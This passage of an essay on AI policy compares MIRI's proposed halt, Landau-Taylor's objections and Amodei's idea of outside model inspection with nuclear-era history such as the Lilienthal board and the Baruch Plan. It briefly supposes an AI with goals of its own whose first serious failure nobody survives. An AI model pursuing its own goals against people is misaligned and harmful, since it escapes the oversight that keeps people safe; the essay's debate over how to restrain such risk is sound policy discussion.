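Landau-Taylor thinks Yudkowsky's premises are absurd, but he grants that the argument for Yudkowsky's plan is "at least locally valid", because the plan would help if the premises were true. He does not grant this to milder plans. He argues that slowing the companies down gains nothing unless people use the extra time well, and he expects American institutions to get worse. MIRI has an answer for its own plan, which is to use the time for alignment research. People who want only a slower pace also need to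 explain what the time is for, and Amodei has tried to do so by proposing that outsiders examine capable models as companies build them.

When Lilienthal's board rejected inspection alone and asked for international ownership, it reasoned as MIRI does. Governments then managed for years without inspection or international ownership, because deterrence gave them a reason for restraint that the board had not relied on. So it matters whether anything milder than a halt could restrain AI in a comparable way. Amodei believes that his measures could, while Yudkowsky expects nobody to survive the first serious failure. The history of the bomb cannot settle this disagreement, because an AI might have goals of its own and a bomb does not.

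Asking for a policy that would work can also do harm if governments refuse it, because the large demand can get in the way of smaller ones, as the Baruch Plan did after 1946. The staged version of MIRI's treaty might avoid this, since a government could take the early steps without accepting the rest.
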